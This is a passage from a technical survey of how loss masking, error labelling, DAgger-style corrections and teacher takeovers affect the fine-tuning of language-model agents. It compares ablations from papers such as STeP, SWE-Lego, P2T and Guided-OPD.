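The kind of output probably matters too. Terminal output often follows from the command and the state of the files, so the model must track both to predict it. The topic of a Wikipedia passage depends on the query, but most of its wording depends on facts about the world. The model therefore learns less about when and how to search from predicting it, which fits the small gains in PaW's search experiments.

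A direct test would train the same agent in the same environment in three ways: with the tool output masked, with it included in the policy-gradient loss, and with it included in a cross-entropy loss at several weights. None of these studies made all of those comparisons.

### Noise, memorised text and small models

It is unclear how much noise a prediction loss can tolerate, because either the noisy shop pages or the high weight may have caused plain cross-entropy to fail in the PaW experiments.

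Zhang and colleagues tried to keep only the useful parts of the tool output by removing repeated lines and standard formatting before SFT, but pass@1 fell slightly, from 7.9% to 7.2%. They also list methods that change the target, such as AAWM, which has the agent write its own description of what matters for the next decision and trains on that instead of the raw output.

ECHO's improvement in prediction was largest on tasks from the same source as its training data, which suggests that the model memorized some details of those tasks as well as learning general facts about terminals. Average cross-entropy doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. The difference matters most when the logs contain private data.

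The models in these experiments were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and their success rates on TerminalBench-2.0 stayed below 13%. The gains did not change consistently with model size. PaW's gain over GRPO on WebShop shrank from 8.0 points at 1.5B to 4.0 at 7B and 2.4 at 14B. From 8B to 14B, ECHO's gain also shrank on its held-out tasks but more than doubled on TerminalBench-2.0. Much stronger models may already predict ordinary terminal output well, so they might gain less from training on it, except with unfamiliar tools.

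## Experiments on masking an agent's mistaken steps

Unlike tool output, which the policy never has to write, the mistakes in a demonstration are text it could easily write. Even successful demonstrations contain mistakes. For example, a strong model fixing a bug may ask to see lines 345 to 381 of a file that has only 380 lines, read the error message, correct the request and go on to solve the task.

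SFT on the whole run makes everything in it more likely, including the bad request. Deleting the request would remove the mistake that the later correction responds to. Some trainers therefore keep the mistaken step in the context and set its loss mask to 0, so that the policy learns to recover from the mistake without being trained directly to make it.

The effect is easy to calculate for a single situation. Suppose the demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability $q(a)$, and the mask leaves a fraction $k(a)$ of those occurrences as targets. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the policy's probabilities are

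$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{q(a)\,k(a)}{\sum_b q(b)\,k(b)}$$

If the demonstrator makes a certain mistake 20% of the time, a policy trained without a mask learns to make it equally often. A mask that catches nine in ten of these mistakes lowers the rate to 2.4%, and one that catches half lowers it to 11%. Masking a mistake stops the policy from imitating it but does not penalise it, so if the mask removes every demonstrated action in some situation, the loss has no target there and the policy largely keeps its earlier behaviour.

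### A teacher that marks errors

*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes STeP, a method that deliberately collects runs containing mistakes. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on half of a set of successful expert runs from WebShop (a simulated shop), ALFWorld (a household game) and SciWorld (simulated science experiments).

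The resulting agent then attempted the remaining tasks while a larger model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, judged each step. When this teacher found an error, it wrote the next step in the first person, with a reflection on the error and an action to correct it. In one example, the agent has to buy a beige bath brush but looks at a green one. The teacher points out the mismatch and selects beige, and the agent completes the purchase.

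Chen and colleagues kept 708 runs that succeeded after at least one correction, leaving out runs with many errors. They mixed these with the first half of the expert runs, so that corrected runs made up about a fifth of the data, and retrained the original Llama model on the mixture. The mask excluded from the loss only the thoughts and actions the teacher had marked as wrong, and the teacher's corrections remained targets.

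The ablation used the same training data with the ordinary loss. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. "Seen" test tasks resemble the training tasks, and "unseen" ones differ from them.

| Training data | WebShop | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | SciWorld seen | SciWorld unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the expert runs | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.541 | 0.624 |
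| All expert runs | 0.565 | 0.688 | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.611 | 0.636 |
| Half, plus corrected runs, no mask | 0.595 | 0.816 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.576 | 0.665 |
| Half, plus corrected runs, errors masked | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.664 | 0.660 | 0.672 |

Without the mask, the average falls only from 0.672 to 0.665, and the score on seen ALFWorld tasks rises from 0.716 to 0.816. The five scores in the last row actually average 0.675. Weighting the test sets by number of tasks widens the gap to about 0.02, because the one set where the mask did badly is fairly small.

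That set has 140 tasks, so the unmasked model solved about 14 more of them, a difference of two standard errors. The mask's largest gain, on unseen SciWorld tasks, is also close to two standard errors. With one training run per version, these results are too mixed to establish whether the mask helps overall. They better support using the corrected runs, which raised the average by 0.041 even without a mask, compared with 0.012 from adding the other half of the expert runs.

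Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions, so the unmasked model benefits from exploring more widely. The teacher's labels may also contribute to the result, because the teacher judges each step after seeing its outcome. In a household search, opening an empty cupboard is a mistake only in hindsight, and masking such steps would remove useful examples of searching.

The ALFWorld result may also have little to do with mistakes. A model that Chen and colleagues trained on expert runs from ALFWorld alone scored 0.822 on the unseen tasks, compared with 0.652 for the model trained on expert runs from all three environments. The score evidently depends a lot on the balance of the training data, which a mask also changes slightly. The SciWorld gain may be equally fragile. The whole method scored lower on SciWorld than ordinary fine-tuning when applied to Mistral-7B (0.571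 against 0.661) and Llama-3-8B (0.630 against 0.664).

### Error messages as labels

Software can find error messages with very little compute, without a teacher having to read every step. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used regular expressions (patterns for matching text) to find error messages in the terminal output of about 18,000 runs in which a large coding model worked on software issues. It then masked the agent's response that had led to each error message.

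They exempted errors that came from reproducing a bug or running a test file. When an agent reproduces a bug, the program is supposed to fail, so the error is a sign that the agent did the step correctly.

Their ablation crosses the mask with a curriculum that starts training on shorter runs and adds longer ones later. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues.

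| | 8B, masked | 8B, unmasked | 32B, masked | 32B, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With curriculum | 42.2 | 40.2 | 52.6 | 50.4 |
| Without curriculum | 41.8 | 39.4 | 51.8 | 48.8 |

The mask added 2.0 and 2.2 points with the curriculum, and 2.4 and 3.0 points without it. Each gain is 10 to 15 issues and no larger than its standard error of about three points. Chance is a less likely explanation because the gains appear at both model sizes and with both training schedules, but all four comparisons use the same test issues and training runs.

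Another result from Tao and colleagues suggests that training can still improve a model when some of the targets are bad. They added 4,000 runs in which the agent found the right file but failed to fix the bug, and the 8B model's score rose from 41.0% to 42.2%. The useful investigation in those runs apparently helped more than the failed fixes hurt. A mask based on error messages would leave many of these fixes in the loss, because a wrong fix often causes no tool error.

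*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a similar mask for ROME, an open-source agent model. It relies on the logs of the software that runs the agent's commands, and removes any turn that triggers a failure, such as an argument of the wrong type, a syntax error or a timeout. For turn $k$, the mask is

$$m_k = m_k^{\text{err}} \cdot m_k^{\text{task}}$$

The first factor is 0 if the turn caused an error. The second is 0 if simple rules classify the turn as irrelevant to the current subtask, for instance because it nearly repeats an earlier turn. ROME also went through extra pretraining and reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from its final scores how much the error mask contributed.

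*Let It Flow* also warns about expert runs that pass their tests despite logical errors. Execution logs do not record such errors, and the ROME team used separate filters to look for them.

### Failures that are not mistakes

Masking every turn followed by a failure can do more harm than leaving some mistakes unmasked. Suppose that at a certain point the demonstrator runs the tests in 80 of 100 trajectories and submits its work untested in the other 20. If the tests fail in 60 of those 80 trajectories, the mask removes the 60 turns that ran them, leaving 20 test runs and 20 untested submissions as targets. The policy then learns to run the tests 50% of the time instead of the demonstrator's 80%.

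Cui, Zhou and Zhuo (2026), in *OriGent*, trained an agent to repair hardware designs, a task in which builds and simulations routinely fail. They masked incomplete responses and tool errors that the agent software reported, but left compiler and simulation failures unmasked so that the model would learn to diagnose them and recover.

The model could learn to respond to a first failure with or without the exemption, because the failure message stays in the context and the next turn is a training target. The exemption matters more when a repair takes several attempts. If the second attempt also fails, a strict mask excludes it from the loss, along with the diagnosis it contains. The exemption also avoids training the agent to compile less often.

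Cui and colleagues used the same mask to shape the model's style. They masked turns whose reasoning was empty or longer than 8,192 tokens, whether or not the actions in those turns were correct. Of 475,724 turns, 39,484 had empty reasoning and 274 had overlong reasoning, about 8% in total.

Fine-tuning raised the model's success rate on a hardware benchmark from 40.8% to 66.8%. The average number of turns per task rose from about 25 to 125. The original model had often stopped after an early edit or a failed build. One would expect a model that has learned to recover from mistakes to persist longer, but training on more than 8,000 successful demonstrations might have had the same effect under any reasonable mask.

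In the reinforcement-learning stage that followed, Cui and colleagues masked a response that hit the length limit if the run passed, but kept its negative gradient if the run failed. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a bad turn in a successful run, but still penalizes one in a failed run. The same rule could handle the wrongly deleted file in the earlier example, provided the trainer can identify the deletion as a mistake.

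False labels do more harm in STeP than in error-log matching, because STeP's teacher also writes a correction. A false match in an error log only removes that turn from the loss. If the teacher wrongly rejects a good step, the mask removes that step from the loss, and training on the correction teaches the policy to apologise for the step and do something else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's reflections and corrections are not always appropriate.

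### Labels based on outcomes

In mathematics, researchers can label mistakes by checking final answers against a reference answer. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to write an answer, then a critique of it, and then a revision if the critique finds an error. They sampled several solutions to each problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. Teacher models wrote the critiques and revisions, and the researchers kept only examples that ended with the right answer. When the first answer was wrong, they masked all of it and trained on the critique and revision.

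Training a 3B Qwen model without this mask lowered its scores on every benchmark in the ablation. This result is more consistent than STeP's, perhaps because the mistake here is an entire solution at the start of the response rather than a bad tool call in a long run. Without the mask, the loss trains the model to begin with a wrong solution at whatever rate the trainer included such examples in the data.

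The ablation covers only the SFT stage, which lowered the 3B model's average score from 34.1 to 26.5. Two rounds of reinforcement learning then raised the score to 39.8, and the benefit of the mask might shrink or disappear over those rounds.

In the second of those rounds, the loss covers the whole response, including wrong first answers that the policy wrote, so a successful revision also gives some credit to the error before it. The reward partly offsets this because, apart from a small term for correct formatting, it is 1 for a response that is right the first time and 0.9 for one that corrects a wrong answer.

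The correctness of the final answer is also a coarse label for the reasoning behind it, so the mask removes correct steps from a solution that went wrong at the end and keeps faulty steps in a solution that happened to reach the right number.

Some tasks allow a separate check after each action. In *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), a teacher model generates an image and edits it over several rounds. Edits that improve the image become training targets, while edits that make it worse stay in the context but are excluded from the loss. This produced 3,473 targets from 800 training prompts. Such a check can catch a bad action that causes no error message, but it would also reject an edit that temporarily makes the image worse to set up a later improvement.

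### Better demonstrations compared with a mask

Masking errors does not fix a demonstration's other weaknesses. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compares error masking with P2T, a method that builds better demonstrations. All the training tasks come from SWE-Gym, a collection of real Python issues.

P2T uses the fix that a human developer wrote for each issue. Language models break the fix down into the facts and intermediate results needed to find it. A teacher that cannot see the fix then works on the issue. At each stage, P2T samples several continuations, may rewrite one step in a continuation to uncover a missing fact, and keeps the shortest continuation that makes enough progress. It rejects any rewritten step that relies on information the run has not yet uncovered.

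The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved after SFT. The first two columns of scores use the same runs, all of which passed their tests. The second also masks turns followed by a tool error, an approach modelled on SWE-Lego.

| Student and teacher | Passing runs | Passing runs, errors masked | P2T, same number of runs | P2T, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder | 39.6 | 40.6 | 42.4 | 50.4 |
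| 32B, GLM-5 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 36.2 | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| 14B, GLM-5 | 34.8 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 42.8 |

The mask raised scores by 0.2 to 1.0 points here, and by 0 to 1.0 points on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues. The average gain over all eight comparisons was 0.6 points, much smaller than the two to three points in *SWE-Lego*.

Several differences could explain this. The students in the new comparison learned from fewer than 1,000 passing runs, versus 18,000 in *SWE-Lego*, and they were different models. The paper's description of the mask also doesn't mention an exemption for turns that reproduce bugs or run tests. If the mask removed those turns too, it may have reduced some of the behaviour that the original exemption protects.

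With all its runs, P2T gained 7.0 to 10.8 points over the unmasked baseline across both benchmarks. Most of that gain came from covering more issues, since the ordinary teachers failed on about two thirds of the training issues and so produced no demonstrations for them. With the same number of runs as the baseline, P2T still outscored the mask in all eight comparisons, but by only about one point on average. Extra computing time does not explain the full gain, because four rounds of ordinary teacher runs used about 20% more of it than P2T but raised the 32B student to only 43.2%, compared with 50.4% for P2T.

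P2T also made the agents cheaper to run. The 32B student trained on Qwen3-Coder's passing runs cost $0.92 per issue, or $0.95 when trained with the mask, while the one trained on P2T's full set cost $0.78. A mask on tool errors keeps many wasteful steps as training targets because they cause no error. In the ordinary passing runs, 7% to 9% of file views showed only content the agent had already seen, and 8% to 9% of runs used up their 100 steps without finishing normally.

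Such a mask can also miss unsupported guesses, which seem to do more damage. Removing P2T's check for information that the run had not yet uncovered lowered the 32B student's score from 50.4% to 43.2%. That drop is several times the largest gain from masking tool errors in the same paper.

A trainer could combine better demonstrations with error masking by masking the tool errors that remain in P2T's runs. The comparison tests the two methods only separately.

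### Separating the mask from other changes

The ablations in STeP, *SWE-Lego*, *Structured Reasoning* and *From Patches to Trajectories* compare training with and without a mask on the same data. This is a much better test of masking than the overall scores of ROME or OriGent, whose training combined error masks with many other changes. However, when a loss averages over target tokens, masking the mistakes also gives the remaining tokens more weight. Masking an equal number of randomly chosen correct steps would show how much of the effect comes from removing the mistakes.

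Testing whether the mistakes are useful as context requires a different control, in which the trainer deletes each mistake and the resulting output from the transcript. The later steps would need checking, since some would refer to the deleted events.

Success rates also combine an agent's ability to avoid mistakes with its ability to recover from them, and the mask is supposed to affect the two differently. To measure recovery, a researcher could start models trained with and without the mask from the same states just after an error and count how often each finishes the task. Counting new errors in ordinary runs would measure how well each model avoids mistakes.

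## Experiments on corrections by humans and teachers

Masking a mistaken step removes a bad example but does not supply a better one. A correction can, but the right way to mask it depends on whether the agent will still receive such help after deployment. The `pytest` run can illustrate the three common forms of correction.

| Correction | Example | Available in use? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
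| Message to the agent | The onlooker writes that packages belong in `.venv` | Yes | Keep it in the context with a mask of 0, and train on the agent's next step |
| Replacement step | A person types the install command in the agent's place | No, the agent has to write it | Train on it |
| Privileged advice | A training script adds a hint taken from the known solution | No | Delete it from the stored input, and train on the step it led to |

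Loss masking is unsuitable for privileged advice because the policy can still read masked text. It would learn to act well with a hint that it will never have in deployment. Deleting the hint from the trajectory trains the policy to take the same step without it.

Training on a step that depends on a hint the policy cannot see can cause the failure that the self-delusion theory describes. The policy can still learn the hint if it is a general rule, such as checking the exit code before moving on, but if the hint names the file to edit in one task, the policy mostly learns to guess file names.

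### DAgger and the learner's own states

A policy that imitates an expert's runs learns only about situations the expert got into. Its first mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation, where more mistakes are likely. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error per step on a 50-step task. It averages 0.5 errors per run if it recovers at once from each error, but about 11 if every step after the first error is also wrong.

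Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to fix this. DAgger runs the current policy and asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy reaches. It adds the answers to the earlier data, retrains the policy on all of it and repeats. The policy's own actions influence which states come up, but only the expert's answers are used as training targets.

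With $T$ steps per run and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, the total expected cost $J$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\text{imitation}}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon, \qquad J(\pi_{\text{DAgger}}) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\epsilon$ is the imitator's error rate on the expert's states. $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single policy on the states that DAgger collected. The factor $u$ is an upper bound on how much one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards.

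When mistakes are easy to repair, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square. When they are hard to repair, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that the bound does not guarantee good results from finite data and assumes that a policy can achieve low loss on the visited states.

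### Human takeover in driving and robotics

Labelling every state is hard for a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by feeling how the car responds, but DAgger often records their steering without applying it to the car. In their variant, a human expert watches the policy drive, takes over when it gets into trouble, and stays in control until the car is safe. The method adds only the human's actions during these takeovers to the training data. In simulated driving around parked cars, the policy learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger or plain imitation.

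HG-DAgger therefore gives the policy's own actions a weight of 0. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested this choice in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. Remote operators used a smartphone to take over a simulated robot arm that was threading a rod through a ring or loading a coffee machine. The researchers then trained policies in different ways on the same data, collected with HG-DAgger. The table gives success rates in percent.

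| Training targets | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Human actions only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| Human and robot actions, sampled uniformly | 80.0 | Not reported |
| Human and robot actions, in equal batches | 87.3 | 85.6 |

Keeping the robot's actions helped, and giving the scarcer human actions half of the training signal helped more. Mandlekar and colleagues explain that a policy trained without its own actions changes so much between rounds that it makes new mistakes that nobody has yet corrected. The scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best checkpoint of each of three training runs, but the gains are large for both tasks.

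A human takeover suggests that the robot's last few actions were bad. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) uses this to weight the training data. Its system, Sirius, sorts actions into demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, human takeovers and robot actions just before a takeover. It then maximises $\mathbb{E}[w\,\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)]$, with a high weight $w$ for takeovers and a low one for the robot actions just before them. The whole system raised success rates by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots over earlier methods.

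*OopsieRecover* (2026) also treats a fixed number of steps before each takeover as evidence of the failure. A fixed window suits a robot that is about to drop something better than it suits a coding agent, because a coding agent's wrong assumption in turn 3 may cause no visible trouble until turn 25, and the turns just before the takeover may be sensible.

Another option is to label bad actions instead of down-weighting them. *π*0.6* (2025) trains a robot policy with an extra input that marks whether an action was better than expected. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to a shop robot and gives human corrections a positive training signal regardless of their estimated advantage. At deployment, the label is always set to positive, so the policy can learn from poor actions without being conditioned to produce them.

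### An expert takes over from a language agent

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, apply the takeover to software agents, with a stronger model replacing the human. A student model starts fixing a bug, and an expert model takes over at a turn drawn at random from 0 to 30 and completes the task. This is the reverse of a teacher prefix, where the teacher starts and the student finishes.

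The student and expert models use different system prompts and tool-call formats, so when the expert takes over, the software rewrites the history in the expert's format. Nothing in the rewritten history shows that another model wrote the earlier turns. For training, the software converts the run back to the student's format.

The student's turns stay in the context with a loss mask of 0, and only the expert's turns are targets. Lauffer and colleagues keep only runs whose final patch passes the tests. They also drop runs in which an agent takes the same action three times in a row or reads files 20 times in a row.

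Their larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on 2,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the expert. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues this student resolved.

| Further training of the 32B student | Resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0 |
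| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0 |
| Takeover training without the mask on student turns | 31.8 |
| Takeover training without the repetition filter | 36.4 |

Training on the student's turns as well removed nearly all of the gain. The drop of 8.2 points is 41 issues, or almost three standard errors, and is one of the clearest effects of masking agent text. The advantage of takeover runs over the same number of full expert runs is only 20 issues and much less certain.

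The smaller, 7B student resolved 17% of SWE-bench Lite with or without the mask, up from 13.3%. The repetition filter mattered more for this student, whose score fell to 11% without it. The expert in that experiment was an open 32B model. Such models tend to get stuck in loops, and masking the student's turns does not remove any loops by the expert from the loss.

Training on its own words can make a model worse when the training runs are badly selected. Without selection, policy-gradient theory suggests that the model should hardly change, because the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over its own samples is zero. The test filter breaks this balance, and here it selects badly. The 32B student passed 36% of comparable training tasks on its own, while the takeover runs passed 62.3%. If the tasks were equally hard, at least four in ten of the passing runs succeeded only because the expert stepped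 in, and without a mask the student's failing steps in those runs also become training targets.

Training the 32B student on runs it had completed successfully by itself also lowered its score sharply, so rescue by the expert cannot be the whole explanation. Repeated passes over the same text may be part of the cause, since they reinforce whichever habits happen to be in the sample. A language model that judged the failed runs found that the unmasked model failed much like the original student. It attributed 47% of the unmasked model's wrong patches to not following instructions, compared with 41% for the student and 24% for the best masked model.

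This seems to contradict the robot-arm result, where the learner's own actions were useful targets, but the two setups differ. A human operator leaves the robot alone as long as it is doing well, whereas the switch to the expert comes at a random turn, so the student's turns before it are not necessarily good. The language model also starts training from the student's weights, so it needs less help to stay near its earlier behaviour. At 7B, that help came from mixing in 1,000 of the student's original expert runs, which turned out to be important.

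The timing of the switch had little measurable effect. With 372 takeover runs in each group, switches in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, a difference of eight issues between the lowest and highest.

### A teacher's answer at every turn

After an expert takes over a run, it soon works in states that its own actions produced, so only its first few turns respond directly to the student's mistakes. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, return to the original DAgger scheme. At each turn, the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher acts less often as training goes on. The teacher also records what it would do at every turn, including those where the student acts.

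The cross-entropy loss applies only to the teacher's answers. When the student acts, its action stays in the history for later turns, and the teacher's answer forms a side branch that ends there. Ortega and colleagues derived this arrangement to avoid self-delusion. To save computing time, the software packs branches that share a history into one sequence and uses a loss mask to keep the gradient the same as if they were separate.

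The students were Qwen3 models with 4B and 8B parameters, and the teacher was a 30B coding model from the same family. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved, out of the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would run in the researchers' setup.

| Training | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
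| Student acts first, then the teacher; teacher's answers as targets | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher alternate at random; teacher's answers as targets | 27.3 | 29.8 |

On-policy distillation lets the student act throughout and pulls its token probabilities toward the teacher's. The lead over on-policy distillation is 17 or 18 tasks at each model size, slightly more than one standard error, and the lead over SFT at 8B is about two standard errors. GRPO barely improved on the untrained models, but it used only 293 of the 2,338 training tasks, so the comparison with it is not fair.

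Li, Qiang and colleagues let the 4B student act alone and measured the KL divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's. Under SFT, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 but rose to 0.126 as training continued, so imitating the teacher's runs for longer made the student less like the teacher in situations the student itself created. With the DAgger-style data, the divergence stayed near 0.10, which supports the intended mechanism.

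Lauffer and colleagues chose takeovers over this scheme because a full run ends in a patch that the tests can check. When the student acts, nobody carries out the teacher's suggestion, so a bad suggestion becomes a training target unnoticed. Writing an answer for every turn also takes more of the teacher's time than a single demonstration, which could be the deciding factor when the teacher is human.

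### Different losses for student and teacher turns

If the trainer has access to the teacher's probabilities, the student's turns need not be masked or replaced. The teacher can score them instead. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, present Guided-OPD, which mixes student and teacher turns at random and trains on both with different losses:

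$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student turn}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher turn}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The first is called reverse KL and the second forward KL. Both are zero when the models assign the same probabilities, but they penalise different mismatches. This made-up example has two possible actions, A and B.

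| Teacher's probabilities (A, B) | Student's probabilities (A, B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the first row, the student often takes an action the teacher would almost never take, and reverse KL penalizes this four times as heavily as forward KL. In the second row, the student rarely takes an action the teacher takes half the time, and forward KL gives the larger penalty. The design therefore discourages bad actions on the student's own turns and encourages the student to learn new actions from the teacher's turns.

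In Guided-OPD, the teacher writes every turn at the start of training. Its share of turns falls to zero over the first 80% of the steps, and the student writes every turn after that. Across two text games and a simulated shop, Guided-OPD raised the average success rate from 11.3% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 15.0% for a 0.6B student, from 16.1% to 19.9% for a 1.7B student, and from 21.1% to 25.4% for a 4B student.

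The 1.7B student also served for the ablations:

| Variant | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Guided-OPD | 19.9 |
| Reverse KL on all turns | 17.8 |
| Forward KL on all turns | 17.0 |
| The two losses swapped | 15.5 |
| Teacher writes a constant 25% of turns | 16.1 |
| Teacher writes a constant 75% of turns | 14.8 |

The losses rank as the argument predicts, although the averages come without error margins. The schedule of teacher turns matters at least as much as the choice of loss. With a constant share of teacher turns, the student did no better than with ordinary distillation without them, apparently because it had come to rely on a teacher that was absent in the test. None of these variants masks the teacher's turns, so comparing them can't show how much of the benefit comes from learning from those turns and how much from having them in the context.

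The paper's motivation is also open to doubt. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that the teacher gives lower probabilities to the student's words as a run gets longer, and concluded that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable. The same pattern would appear if the student were making more mistakes and the teacher were correctly giving them low probabilities.

### Simulated users in Agent-Reflex

A takeover replaces the agent's words, but people who use an agent mostly just tell it what is wrong. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, train an 8B model for such remarks and for faulty tools. They collected failed and successful runs on the same tasks, and had a model find the first wrong turn in each failure and write general recovery rules, called skills. The fine-tuning data then uses each skill in different ways:

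| Training example | Stored input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | The failed run up to the first wrong turn | A successful continuation, written with the skill in view |
| Fresh start | The task alone | A successful run, written with the skill in view |
| User correction | The failed run, then a simulated user's remark based on the skill | A successful continuation, written after reading the remark |

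The skill is removed from the input because it is privileged advice. The user's remark stays because real users will make such remarks. The loss covers only the continuation, so the agent's mistake and the remark are masked context. To check each continuation, the software restores the environment to its state at the mistake and tests whether the task succeeds from there.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, the mask excludes tool output and simulated user messages from the clipped policy-gradient loss. A second loss brings the skills back. The current policy scores each token it wrote twice, with and without the skill in its context, and the token's gradient is

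$$-\gamma_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad \gamma_t = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\beta\,[\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{skill},\, y_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})]\big)$$

Since $\gamma_t$ is always positive, this loss raises the probability of every token it covers, even tokens that conflict with the skill. On text the policy wrote, the effect of a uniform weight averages out, so only differences in $\gamma_t$ have a lasting effect. On a user's message or tool output, the loss would train the policy to imitate that text, so the mask is as important for this loss as for the policy gradient.

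The ablation removes one kind of training example at a time and tests the model on two benchmarks with faulty tools and erratic users. Without user corrections, the scores fell from 45.9 to 43.0 and from 12.3 to 10.9. Without self-reflection examples, they fell further, to 41.3 and 8.9. Removing examples also shrinks the training set, and Dong and colleagues do not compare different masks on the same examples, so these results are stronger evidence for the value of the data than for the value of the masking.

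Simulated remarks are also probably easier to learn from than real ones. The simulator has the relevant skill and comments right after the first mistake, whereas a real user may notice much later or be wrong. Models also supplied the corrections in the software-engineering experiments. The real human corrections come from driving and robotics, with only one operator for the threading task and three for the coffee machine task.

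### Learning from the feedback itself

Masking feedback has a drawback when users want a good answer the first time. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an 8B Llama model answer a question, read a critique by a much larger Qwen model, and try again. Ordinary GRPO on both attempts can teach the model to use critiques well without improving its first attempt.

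They tried two remedies. The first treats the critique as privileged advice. It deletes the first attempt and the critique, then trains the model to give the revised answer in response to the original question. The second keeps GRPO on both attempts and adds a cross-entropy loss for predicting the critique. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct, without any feedback.

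| Test | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Revised answer as target | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

On two of the three puzzles, both remedies more than doubled the score. On Binary Matrix, two-attempt GRPO was already enough. The gains in mathematics were small. The MATH500 and AIME24 rows come from models trained on one of two mathematics datasets.

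The policy wrote the revised answer with the critique in its context, so deleting the critique makes the answer off-policy. An importance ratio could correct for this in principle, but if deleting the critique lowers each token's probability by 5%, the ratio for a 200-token answer is about 0.00004. Song and colleagues found training with these ratios unstable, with or without clipping, and got better results by dropping them.

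They also had to change the baseline. If 95% of revised answers are correct, two thirds of all groups of eight contain only correct ones, and subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, leaves no training signal in those groups. They subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead, so a correct revision still gets a large advantage when most first attempts fail.

Of the two methods, critique prediction is more similar to training on tool output. Like ECHO, it provides a gradient even when every attempt fails. The critique follows a separate prompt that asks for feedback, so the model learns to write critiques when asked and not in the middle of an answer. The model can then critique its own answers, and several rounds of this improved them further.

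Part of the gain may come from ordinary imitation of a stronger model. A critique from a 235-billion-parameter model can contain reasoning that the smaller model lacks, and learning to predict the critique teaches the smaller model that reasoning. A user's remark that the agent has put a package in the wrong folder teaches far less, and predicting the exact wording of many such remarks could add the kind of noise that hurt training with plain cross-entropy in the shopping experiments.

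## Experiments on teacher-written prefixes in reinforcement learning

In the takeover experiments, a student started each task and an expert finished it. Some trainers reverse this order for very hard tasks, because GRPO gets no gradient from a task when every attempt at it fails. A teacher writes the opening, or prefix, and the policy continues from there.

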